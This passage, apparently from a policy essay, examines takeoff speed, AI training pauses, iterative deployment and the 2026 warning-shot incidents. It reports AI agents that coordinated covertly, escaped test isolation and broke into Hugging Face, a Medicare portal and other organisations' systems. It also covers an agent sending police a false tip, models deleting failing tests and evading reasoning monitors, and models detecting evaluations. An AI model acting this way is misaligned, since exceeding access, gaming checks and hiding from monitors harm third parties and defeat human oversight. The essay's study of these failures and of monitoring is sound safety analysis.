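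Delaying a training run while other research continues does even less. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The delay may still have been worthwhile for the security work staff did during it, but that benefit doesn't come from AI arriving later.

### Objections to the proposals

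Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports a chilly reception for Amodei's plan outside Anthropic. One possible objection is regulatory capture, in which companies shape regulations to their own advantage. Risk assessments and licensed auditors could give large companies such an advantage if their cost kept smaller rivals out. The objection applies less to the waiting period, since the wait would most hurt the companies whose newest models speed up their research most.

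Dave Karpf wants regulation but objects to Amodei's influence over it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to go public when Amodei called for a slowdown in September. This is a reason to let an independent agency set the length of the wait. Anthropic chose 14 days for itself, though Amodei recommends at least 60, which supports Karpf's point.

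Competition law makes a voluntary slowdown risky, because it generally bars rival companies from agreeing to limit what they produce. A delay required by law would largely avoid this problem, since companies would be obeying the government rather than making a deal with each other, but the requirement might come too late.

Companies also fear rivals who don't wait. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes leading developers who see a possible need to slow down but would each be at too great a disadvantage if they did so alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that Anthropic won't slow down on its own, apart from admitting embedded evaluators, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve recursive self-improvement. Häggström replies that a company on track to destroy the world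 should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever its rivals do.

The faster AI progresses, the further a company falls behind by pausing alone. If a company paused for 90 days, a rival that started level with it would end up 1.6 times ahead in software efficiency at sixfold yearly progress, and about 80 times ahead at ten times that pace. The larger lead would also give the rival a much greater advantage in building the next model. A voluntary pause is therefore least likely to last when progress is fastest, which is a reason to agree on a common rule before then.

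### Days or capability gained

A fixed wait gives evaluators the same number of days, but their findings become outdated faster as progress speeds up. After a 90-day review at the sixfold pace, the company's software is 1.6 times as efficient as it was when the evaluators started, so most of what they learned probably still applies. If it is 80 times as efficient, they may need to start again. The wait would prevent some of that improvement, though Gould and Bostock's results suggest that much of it would still happen using the previous model.

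A rule could instead limit how much capability a company may gain before the next review. Ord lists possible restrictions on recursive self-improvement, including a maximum gain per month and enforced pauses at set capability levels. Suppose companies had to pass a 90-day review for every threefold gain in software efficiency. If efficiency grows sixfold a year, that gain takes 224 days. At twice that pace it takes 112 days, so in both cases reviewers could finish before the next review was due. At ten times the pace it takes only 22 days, and the company would have to wait for the reviewers. Its software could then improve by at most about 86-fold a year, instead of 60-million-fold.

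Such a rule would slow companies only when progress was faster than the reviews. But somebody would have to measure the gain, and benchmarks are imprecise and easy to optimise for, while anyone can count 90 days. Amodei's proposal already needs some measurement, because it covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", and a company could try to avoid the wait by splitting a large improvement into many small ones. A better rule might require both a minimum wait after each major model and a further review whenever the total gain since the last review exceeded a set limit, so that companies couldn't avoid review by splitting improvements.

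### Whether a lower ceiling would change the dates

Lowering the software ceiling from 13 orders of magnitude to 9 would hardly change any of these dates. On the logistic curve, with software improving sixfold a year far below the ceiling, the lower ceiling would delay the next threefold gain by less than a second. Even a ceiling only one order of magnitude above present systems would delay that gain only from 224 days to 275. Doubling the pace of improvement would shorten the wait from 224 days to 112.

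The ceiling matters more for institutions that take years to set up. If software improved at ten times the sixfold pace without slowing near the ceiling, a law that took two years would arrive ten months after software reached a ceiling of 9 orders of magnitude, but two months before it reached a ceiling of 17. Legislators would miss nearly all of the growth in both cases, so neither gives them a reason to start later.

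A lower ceiling could indirectly push back the dates if progress began to slow long before reaching it, as in Davidson and Houlden's model. Regulators would then have more time, but they could adjust the waits without knowing where the ceiling was, because they would see the slowdown in the generation times and capability gains that companies reported. The deadline would disappear only if the ceiling were so low that AI could never become dangerous enough to need such reviews.

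## Iterative deployment and early AI help with safety research

The case for iterative deployment is that a weak system shows a fault while the harm is still small, the developer finds a fix, and the next, more capable system starts with that fix in place. If this keeps working, nobody has to foresee every problem with superintelligence. The approach needs three things:

- Each system is only a little more capable than the last, so that few new faults appear at once.
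- The developer has enough time to find the faults and test the fixes before the next system arrives.
- Faults look much the same before and after AI becomes able to take control from people, because a mistake after that point may be impossible to correct.

A faster takeoff leaves less time between systems, but it needn't make the steps larger, and it doesn't determine whether the faults stay recognisable.

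### OpenAI's argument and how its practice changed

In 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that many people at the company thought the safest path was for AGI to arrive soon and then improve slowly. Two outsiders who don't fully accept this view reconstructed the reasoning in *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*. In their reconstruction, only a handful of laboratories, all Western, led the field at the time, so they could coordinate more easily than a larger group could later. Waiting would also let unused computing power build up, and AI could leap ahead when somebody used it all at once. Finally, a month during takeoff is more useful than a month before it, because researchers can experiment on powerful systems and governments can respond to what they see. It could therefore make sense to reach AGI sooner if that made takeoff slower.

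One commenter objected that companies can't choose a slow takeoff, since takeoff speed depends mostly on the technology. They can bring AGI forward, but they can't be sure of getting the extra time later. Another commenter guessed that giving up six months now would gain about three months during takeoff, which is worthwhile only if the later months are more than twice as valuable. A third guessed that they are ten times as valuable for alignment research. Nobody has measured either number. Hope for easy coordination has also weakened, since leading developers in 2026 think they may need to slow down but fear doing so alone.

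OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* describes the company's approach as "learning from iterative deployment rather than just theoretical principles". But under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI can't release a model whose dangerous capabilities reach the "High" level until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the "Critical" level, the framework requires safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release the model.

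By 2026 OpenAI was finding serious faults before release. In July, it paused internal use of a new model that had deliberately worked around a security scanner. Each of the model's steps had looked acceptable by itself, so OpenAI rebuilt its safeguards to judge whole sequences of actions. It also turned such incidents into tests. Limited use had exposed a fault in time for the company to fix it, which is how iterative deployment is meant to work.

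OpenAI then began to apply the same method to training. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful attempts) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI also put its largest planned run on hold while it looked for evidence of alignment in smaller runs. It estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the compute needed to run the monitored models.

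In September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any such training run on a leading model. Its eventual aim is a safety case, a full evidence-based argument about the risk, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. It acknowledged that such rigour is hard to achieve for AI because each new level of capability brings its own complexity. This is also a problem for iterative deployment, which relies on each new level resembling the last.

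On November 18, 2026, the company published OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, which divides a model's life into three stages. The model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026), in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*, lists the main safeguards for each:

| Stage | How people use the model | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
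| Research | Training and testing in isolated environments | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal use | Employees' ordinary work | Alignment, automatic filters and monitoring |
| Public release | Use by individuals and organisations | Alignment, automatic filters and later investigation |

OpenAI relies on isolating models during research because it doesn't think alignment alone can yet prevent harm. Once employees start using a model for their work, it can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. OpenAI considers this a major change in risk, so it first tests the model's alignment and how well monitors can detect bad behaviour. One test replays records of past work by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to see how the new model behaves. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI has delayed some models, including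 GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

A model can do more damage at one stage than at the last without becoming more capable, because it gains access to more systems. Researchers can also run larger groups of models than the public ever does. 日本時事新聞 mentions that OpenAI had 10,000 agents work together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. An AI system could therefore be at its most powerful months before anyone outside the company uses it, and before the company can learn anything from a public release.

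### What a slow takeoff would mean for safety researchers

In 2022 Shlegeris argued that takeoff speed determines what safety researchers should do. If takeoff is fast, the danger of an AI takeover never becomes much more obvious than it is today, and the people who already worry about it have to do most of the alignment research. If takeoff is slow, companies will meet many alignment problems in weaker systems and assign many people to them. The researchers who already worry about takeover should then try to predict which problems the companies will neglect.

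Shlegeris thought developers would obviously use their existing AI to help check newer AI's answers. It now seemed to him that researchers who had proposed this were working out the limits of something companies would do anyway.

The alignment researcher John Wentworth agreed that the two cases differ but didn't expect a slow takeoff to make the danger more obvious. Companies often train models on people's ratings of their answers, which rewards a model for hiding its faults as well as for fixing them. Shlegeris replied that people do notice when a widely used system is slightly misaligned, as they did when Facebook's news feed promoted whatever drew clicks. Wentworth answered that Facebook changed its feed because people had noticed, and that the remaining problems are those that users can't see or don't blame on the feed.

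Suppose a system has 100 faults, of which users can see 50, and each new release removes 80% of the remaining visible ones. After three releases, less than one visible fault remains on average, and complaints have fallen by more than 99%. A company that judged safety by complaints would think it had nearly finished, even though all 50 hidden faults remain.

Developers can look for faults that customers would never see. OpenAI has automated monitors that examine its models' actions and written reasoning, and it tests how easy each model is to monitor. Cheating is easier to catch when a model writes down that it intends to cheat. But if training teaches models to leave such intentions out, monitors can miss faults just as customers do, which is the problem Wentworth describes.

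Other commenters doubted that work by companies would carry over to more capable systems. A team building a self-driving car could make it behave with 1,001 small patches, such as a slight preference for looking at street signs, and learn nothing that helps with a general AI. Safety research might also need more calendar time than even a slow takeoff allows, because people take years to refine ideas and persuade each other, however many work on a problem.

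OpenAI now delays training and uses a lot of computing power for monitoring because of faults in existing systems, which supports part of Shlegeris's prediction. It is still unclear whether developers are fixing the faults that would matter most in a superintelligence.

### Does the decisive system have to work first time?

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, think iterative deployment fails at the most important step. At some point an AI becomes able to take control. Its developers have to make it safe using evidence from systems that didn't have this ability, and if they are wrong, they won't get another try.

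In an exchange with Shlegeris, Yudkowsky compared this to raising a dragon in a city. Keepers can learn a lot from a baby dragon, but what they learn must still apply when it is grown and strong enough to burn the city down. The argument is the same whether the dragon takes a day or a decade to grow up, and whether there is one dragon or a hundred, so Yudkowsky denies that a gradual takeoff removes the problem.

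Christiano agrees that developers must get the first critical attempt right. He thinks Yudkowsky often confuses this with the stronger claim that experiments and failures before that attempt can teach developers nothing about alignment. Engineers often get something right the first time after testing it under other conditions. Shlegeris gives the example of a machine built in America, which usually works when someone takes it to Australia.

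A machine, however, behaves the same way in any country, while an AI might behave well only while it lacks a real chance to take control. Another participant compared this to a satellite with separate software for testing and for launch, where engineers could test only the testing software. Shlegeris accepts that it would be foolish to trust an AI with power merely because it behaved well without any. He thinks developers need to make sure the AI isn't working against them by the time it gains that power.

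Shlegeris distinguishes the level of capability at which an AI starts to plot against people from the level at which it could succeed. The dragon comparison treats these as one. If AIs start plotting well before they could succeed, developers can catch weak AIs at it and test remedies. If they start well after, developers will have AIs more capable than themselves that aren't plotting and can help with alignment. The first-try problem is worst if the two levels are close together. He sees no strong reason to expect this if progress is gradual, though he doesn't consider his own arguments very robust.

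Yudkowsky replied with a numerical example. Suppose 24 things change between AIs whose failures people can survive and AIs whose failures they can't. Twelve give early signs. People foresee another six and create them on purpose to study them, but the last six come as a surprise. He thinks everyone dies if those last six cause a third of the safety methods to fail.

One reply was that two-thirds of the methods might be enough if an AI has to defeat all of them. If five safeguards each have an independent one in three chance of failing, the chance that all five fail is 1 in 243. But if an AI could defeat all five with the same trick, the chance would still be one in three, so the number of safeguards matters less than how different they are.

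Shlegeris also doubts that so many things would change at once, because machine learning doesn't normally have many sudden jumps of this kind. If 24 changes were spread evenly over a thousandfold rise in effective compute, developers who released a model after every threefold gain would face about four changes at a time, instead of all 24 in a single release at the end. Small steps make surprises easier to handle, but one step still takes AI past the point where it could take control.

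Several critics of the first-try argument, including Shlegeris, emphasise how much would change if AI stayed near human level for a few years. People could study serious misalignment in AIs that can't yet overpower them. They could also have those AIs do safety research, or give them jobs that people wouldn't trust to a superintelligence. Such AIs would also make it much more obvious that superintelligence might be coming. One participant thought that three years near human level would make an AI takeover about a third as likely.

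Another participant answered that people who plan around such a period are too confident about what it will look like, and that their hopes could all fail for the same reason. Yudkowsky thinks developers wouldn't use the time well. He pointed out that AI models were already cheating, for instance by deleting software tests their code had failed, and that nobody had stopped development to deal with it. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 show that a company will sometimes stop for such reasons, but the pauses lasted about two weeks or less, and one company's pause doesn't oblige its competitors to stop.

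### Whether early AI can do safety research

In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, writes that the company hopes to use each generation of AI to make the next one safer and easier to control. Lehane adds that AI agents can already do some research tasks that would take skilled people several days.

*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* lists the assumptions behind this kind of plan. Building an AI that helps with alignment has to be much easier than solving alignment, and checking alignment research has to be much easier than doing it. The helper also has to be safe enough to use. Such a helper could then help build a somewhat better one that is also safe, and so on.

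The best evidence that AI can do some safety research comes from an experiment at Anthropic. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) had AI agents research ways to reduce ten alignment failures, including deception and sycophancy, in small open models. The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

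In each case people had already identified the fault and found a way to measure it, so the agents could try a method, check the score and try again, much as AI learns to play chess or write working code. Such success is valuable if the faults that matter are already known, but it provides little evidence about hidden faults. A method that lowers a model's measured deception might do so by making the deception harder to detect.

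In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether AI can recognise good safety research. They asked models to choose the better research proposal in each of 92 pairs and compared the answers with experts' labels. The best model agreed with the labels 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for people. In *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, Sarah Wang (2026) reports a November rerun in which two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it.

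With only 92 pairs, a model that guessed at random would usually score between 40% and 60%. The best score is therefore hard to distinguish from luck, and the results are too imprecise to show that newer models are getting worse. People also disagreed with the labels nearly a quarter of the time, so even experts don't have a very reliable standard.

These experiments cast doubt on the assumption that checking research is much easier than doing it. AI did research well when it had a score to show what worked, but judged proposals badly without one. *TASTE* covers only proposals, though, and finished research may be easier to judge because it comes with results. For now, people would have to choose which problems to work on, and this limits how much AI labour can speed up safety research. In Bodkin's takeoff model, capabilities research also slows because some of the judgement it needs is hard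 to check.

Even if AI greatly speeds up safety research, less of it may be done by the time AI reaches a given level of capability, because AI may speed up capabilities research more. At the usual sixfold yearly gain, software takes about 15 months to become ten times as efficient. If AI makes capabilities research progress ten times as fast, the same gain takes 47 days. If AI makes safety research only three times as fast, those 47 days produce 141 days' worth of safety work, less than a third of what people would have done in the 15 months.

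### Fast progress and large steps

The size of the step between releases depends on how often a company releases models as well as on how fast they improve. At a sixfold yearly gain, a company that releases a model every two years takes 36-fold steps. If progress were ten times faster, a company could release a model every 22 days and take only threefold steps. Its users would meet fewer new faults at once, but its engineers would have three weeks to fix them instead of two years.

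Shlegeris roughly estimates how large a step might be safe. If developers had worked hard to prevent reward hacking, which means earning rewards without doing the intended task, and their methods had kept working until AI could basically replace AI researchers, he thinks the methods would probably work for one more order of magnitude of effective compute. Developers could partly test this by deliberately weakening the reward system to imitate a model that has outgrown it. He expects real companies to be far more reckless than this.

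The table shows what this would mean if each release needed 60 days of study, counting only gains from software:

| Pace of software progress | Gain during 60 days of study | Time for a tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| Sixfold a year | 1.3-fold | 15 months |
| Twice that pace | 1.8-fold | 8 months |
| Ten times that pace | 19-fold | 7 weeks |

At the first two paces, developers could finish several studies before the model had improved tenfold. At the third, they would pass Shlegeris's limit within the 60 days unless they held back development. If takeoff is fast enough, they therefore have to choose between taking larger steps, doing less study and pausing.

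To limit the steps, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggest in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 30, 2026) that companies agree on capability thresholds and pass each one only after showing that they have enough safeguards. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports that Jakub Pachocki had proposed perplexity as the shared measure a week earlier. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of ten is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options.

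Perplexity changes smoothly, so companies could set thresholds as close together as they liked. But a small improvement in prediction could still give a model a new ability to deceive monitors, and better tools or wider access can make a model more dangerous without improving its predictions. OpenAI wants the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, which seems more relevant to safety. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal doesn't specify where that threshold should be or who would check that companies respect it.

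As with oversight, lowering the software ceiling from 13 orders of magnitude to 9 barely affects the next few releases if the pace and the size of the steps stay the same. The first-try problem disappears only if the ceiling is below the level at which AI could take control. Iterative deployment would then be much safer, because people could correct any fault they found.

The ceiling matters more if each generation of AI has to align the next until AI reaches it. With a tenfold gain per generation, software ceilings of 9, 13 and 17 orders of magnitude would require 9, 13 and 17 handovers. If each handover had a 95% chance of going well, the chance that all of them did would be 63%, 51% or 42%. Rushing the handovers would reduce that chance more than a higher ceiling would. If rushing lowered the chance of success at each handover to 90%, the chance that all 13 went well would drop from 51%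 to 25%. These percentages are invented, and success might become more likely as the AIs improve. People could also reduce the number of handovers by stopping well below the ceiling.

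## Warning shots and the time needed to respond

A failure in a weak AI system can help prevent a disaster in a stronger one only if people learn of it and act in time. In August 2026 OpenAI called a break-in by its own AI agents a "warning shot", and OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed several other failures that year. The dates of these incidents show how long people take to respond to a warning, which can be compared with how quickly AI improves.

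### What a useful warning requires

For a warning shot to be useful, four things have to happen:

- Containment: the failure comes while people can still stop the system and repair most of the damage.
- Detection: somebody notices the failure.
- Interpretation: the people in charge work out what went wrong and what it would mean in a more capable system.
- Response: companies or governments act before AI becomes much stronger.

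Containing AI failures depends directly on takeoff speed. Suppose the first visible failures come from systems with a hundredth of the effective compute needed to take control. If effective compute grows sixfold a year, people have 31 months to respond before systems reach that level. At ten times that pace they have three months, and a developer that releases models in large steps might never see the containable failures.

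People have to detect a warning shot, interpret it and respond within that time. How long this takes depends mostly on monitoring, evidence and institutions. A faster takeoff doesn't necessarily make it take longer, but it does mean AI improves more during each day of delay.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security weaknesses. It intended many of the agents to work alone and without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they found ways to leave messages for one another and get online. While looking for answers to the test, they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They later gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's research network. Muncaster's Infosecurity Magazine article *OpenAI* (2026) reports METR's finding that 1,206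 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and that more than 700 took part in the attack.

OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. The first message dates from May 12, and in late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and other agents reaching the internet. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27. Responders traced the activity to the message board, but the staff on call decided the test could continue.

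On July 5 OpenAI opened a security investigation because the agents had overloaded a shared service. Rebuilding the service wiped the message board, but the people leading the response didn't know the board existed, so the tests resumed. By July 8 the agents had made a new one, and on July 11 they were running code on Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face announced a security incident on July 16, three days before OpenAI's monitoring triggered an alert. OpenAI then began stopping the tests, and it notified Hugging Face and the public on July 21.

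The alarm came eight days after the agents got into Hugging Face's servers, but almost eight weeks after OpenAI's staff first saw agents online without permission. For most of that time, OpenAI hadn't worked out what the early sightings meant, because nobody had connected them or passed them to the people who could stop the tests. OpenAI already had monitors that read its models' written reasoning, but it wasn't running them on these tests. It calculates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

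### Failures that came to light months later

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the review, which began on July 23 and covered 141,006 test runs. By the next day, Anthropic had found that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April, so the break-ins had gone undetected for up to three months. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed them.

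OpenAI's breach of an Australian government website took longer to reach the people affected. On June 19 an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a portal for statistics from Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in parliament to trace what happened next:

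- By August 12, OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach, after a review that covered billions of training and test runs.
- On September 10, OpenAI emailed an address that the responsible agency uses for security tips from the public. Staff first saw the message almost 36 hours later.
- On September 15, the agency confirmed the weakness in its portal.
- Nine days after the email, the news reached the prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute.

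OpenAI sent the email 83 days into the 92-day process. Better handling of incoming email would have saved the government a few days at most. The breach was public by September 24, and Coker (2026) reported in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese had criticised OpenAI's response.

A smaller failure took almost as long to report. On July 18 Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The model sent a Philadelphia police website a false tip about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic notified them on October 7. The website's ordinary spam filter had kept the tip from being forwarded, which contained the failure before anyone detected it.

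| Failure | Time until the developer noticed | Further time until it notified those affected |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in, July 11 | 8 days | 2 days |
| Three break-ins by Claude models, from April | Up to about 3 months | 3 days |
| Medicare portal, June 19 | Up to 54 days | 29 days |
| False police tip, July 18 | 81 days for both steps | – |

### Disagreement about what went wrong

Anthropic at first judged the three break-ins by its models to be closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with the company that ran the tests had left them connected. The models therefore mistook real systems for part of the exercise.

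In September Anthropic revised this judgement and called the models' actions misaligned. Its researchers had edited a transcript to make it clearer that Claude Mythos 5 was not in a simulation. The model acknowledged that real harm was more likely but still attacked. Disconnecting the test machines would fix an operational failure, but misaligned behaviour also requires changes to training. For more than a month, anyone relying on Anthropic's first account would have had good reason to fix only the test environment.

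OpenAI's investigation found faults in both its training and its tests. During training, OpenAI had sometimes rewarded agents for getting around restrictions. The test that led to the break-in had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board. Agents that could not succeed honestly kept trying riskier methods instead of giving up.

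Cris Thomas, a security specialist quoted by Muncaster, blames the people who designed the experiment, lowered the safeguards and kept it running. OpenAI's results partly support him. When OpenAI tested the model with the instructions and controls it uses for ChatGPT, the model's tendency to break into infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. But developers often test models without these controls to find out what they can do, so the behaviour can still cause harm.

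Independent investigators could help settle such disputes, but OpenAI limited what they examined. METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis on August 26, the same day as OpenAI's own technical report. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI had asked them to examine only the period from July 7 to 13. That excludes the May sightings and the June alert, which are the best evidence of how OpenAI handled early warnings.

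The later incidents made the general problem easier to recognise. In October Anthropic described most of its newly reported cases as "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task. OpenAI had listed persistence on seemingly impossible tasks among the causes of the Hugging Face break-in. A fault that appears at two companies is less likely to come from one badly designed test.

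### How quickly companies and governments responded

Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day its review began. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it then built a system that detects and blocks attempts to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations after the October disclosures.

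OpenAI isolated the model behind the Hugging Face break-in and began requiring monitoring of the written reasoning in more of its research. It also changed its rule for severe alerts, so responders are now expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. The agents had kept working for 22 days after the June 27 alert.

OpenAI paused some of its work twice. It announced the first pause, the two-week halt to reinforcement learning, on August 18, four weeks after it disclosed the break-in, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). The second lasted from September 20 to October 1 and covered training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models. OpenAI explains in *Managing frontier AI risk* that this pause began after a research model gained limited internet access. The changes made over the summer had therefore not prevented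 another containment failure, though OpenAI stopped more of its work in response to this one.

Governments moved more slowly. In August, fifteen state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI asking for more details, and Alabama's attorney general followed with a subpoena, according to CyberScoop. Australia's government set up a taskforce and ordered a rapid review, and it plans to introduce an AI safety law in 2027.

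On September 29, AI companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. The accord followed the summer's incidents, but that doesn't prove they caused it. *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (IANS, 2026) does link incidents of this kind to a White House directive that AI companies secure their systems.

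The European Union already had the AI Act, and its power to enforce the Act's rules on leading models began on August 2. In October, the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information, which Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) calls the first test of that power. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, writes that formal investigations could open in December or slip to January, with possible fines of up to 3% of yearly sales.

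The investigations may also fail. Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that the AI Act exempts research and that lawyers dispute whether it covers these incidents. The Commission may argue that the companies failed to assess the risks of their internal research.

The table shows how much more efficient AI software would become between OpenAI's disclosure on July 21 and each response:

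| Response | Days after disclosure | Gain at sixfold a year | Gain at ten times that pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic stops its cybersecurity tests | 2 | 1.01 | 1.1 |
| OpenAI announces its first pause | 28 | 1.1 | 4 |
| White House accord | 70 | 1.4 | 31 |
| Deadline for hiring auditors | 163 | 2.2 | about 3,000 |
| Deadline for minimum standards | 194 | 2.6 | about 14,000 |

The count should arguably start in late May, when OpenAI's staff first saw the problem. The standards are due about 250 days later. In that time, software becomes 3.4 times as efficient at today's sixfold pace, 12 times at double that pace and about 200,000 times at ten times that pace. If responding to another warning took as long, the warning would have to come from a system at least that far below the dangerous level for the response to arrive in time. This is plausible at today's pace. At ten times the pace,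 the system would have to be more than five orders of magnitude below the dangerous level, and people might not see the relevance of a failure in something so much weaker.

Automation can shorten some of these delays far more than others. A monitor can stop a run within seconds, and a company can search its old records in a day. Negotiating standards or passing a law still takes months or years. In a fast takeoff, governments would probably have to decide in advance how to respond to a given kind of failure, and obtain the legal powers to do it. Amodei's proposed law would provide some of those powers.

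### Whether people will heed the next warning

Frequent failures could make people less responsive. Only six of the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic reviewed involved a break-in. A monitor that caught all six but wrongly flagged 1% of the other runs would produce about 1,400 false alarms, so fewer than one alert in 200 would be real. Staff who deal with such alerts every day may start to dismiss them. The public could get used to AI incidents too, especially if most, like the Philadelphia tip, do little harm.

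People have ignored serious warnings in other fields. Engineers found damaged seals after several space shuttle flights, but managers came to accept the damage. In 1986 a seal failed and the shuttle Challenger was destroyed. A bad experience can also improve preparation. After an outbreak of the respiratory disease MERS in 2015, South Korea changed its rules so that laboratories could use new tests quickly in an emergency, which helped it respond to Covid-19 in early 2020. Many countries that had not had such an outbreak were less prepared.

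The incidents of 2026 count against the strongest form of this objection, that warnings about AI change nothing. OpenAI delayed valuable training runs, and Anthropic searched its records because of a competitor's failure. Governments asked questions and set deadlines, even though the damage was limited. But most of the changes inside the companies concern isolation and monitoring, which let development continue with better safeguards. The pauses were short, and the accord is voluntary. These responses show that companies will act on a warning when the sacrifice is moderate, but they provide much less evidence about whether companies would stop for a year if a warning required it.

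A more capable AI might also hide its failures. Developers could reconstruct the 2026 incidents because the models wrote down much of what they were doing. Some of OpenAI's agents debated in writing whether the attack was authorised, and a few refused to join. Anthropic found that Claude never tried to conceal evidence. These cases can't show how often models successfully hide their actions, since the public knows only about failures that somebody detected.

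AI models may already be getting better at hiding misbehaviour. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that its newest model was, in some tests, better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its reasoning. If models learn to hide misbehaviour before they are able to take control, visible warnings will become rarer as the danger grows. A slower takeoff would give researchers more time to study models that still reveal what they are doing.

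Models also increasingly notice when people are testing them. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. If a model behaves well only when it suspects it is being tested, it could pass every evaluation and fail for the first time in real use, where it may have far more access.

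Tests become misleading when a model can tell them apart from real use and changes its behaviour accordingly. Suspicion alone doesn't make a test useless, because a model that suspected a test equally often during real work would have no reason to behave differently in the two settings. The 96% figure covers only evaluations, so it doesn't show how well the model can tell them apart from real use.

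In the Claude break-ins, the models made the opposite mistake and took reality for a test. Early in its run, Mythos 5 reasoned that its plan would be unacceptable on the real internet. It then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks gave the year as 2026. A newer research model realised that its target was real and stopped. Anthropic cautions that three incidents are too few to establish a trend. But they do show that believing it is in a test can make a model more dangerous as well as better behaved, so developers can't solve the problem by making every situation look like a test.

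### Whether a low ceiling would make failures recoverable

As with oversight and releases, the height of a distant software ceiling barely affects the time available after a warning. A ceiling close to the dangerous level would lengthen that time. Suppose a warning comes from a system with a tenth of the effective compute of a dangerous one, and growth follows the logistic curve:

| Ceiling | Time to respond at sixfold a year | At twice that pace |
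|---|---|---|
| Far above the dangerous level | 15 months | 8 months |
| Twice the dangerous level | 20 months | 10 months |
| 10% above the dangerous level | 31 months | 15 months |

If the upper limit of intelligence were below the level at which AI could take control, people could wait for Australia's 2027 law or a long European investigation without risking a permanent loss of control. Most of the reasons for responding quickly to warnings would no longer apply.

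Some harm would still be irreversible. If the agent in the Medicare portal had copied and published patients' records, no later law could have made them private again. An AI that could never take over might still help someone kill many people.

The ceiling would also have to apply to groups of AI systems. OpenAI found that the agents in the Hugging Face incident achieved far more by sharing discoveries and computing power than any of them could have alone. A large group might therefore be able to take control even if each agent's ability is limited. Nobody knows what level of ability is dangerous for a single agent or a group, so planners can't yet rely on a low ceiling to make a slow response safe.

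## Plans that do depend on the ceiling

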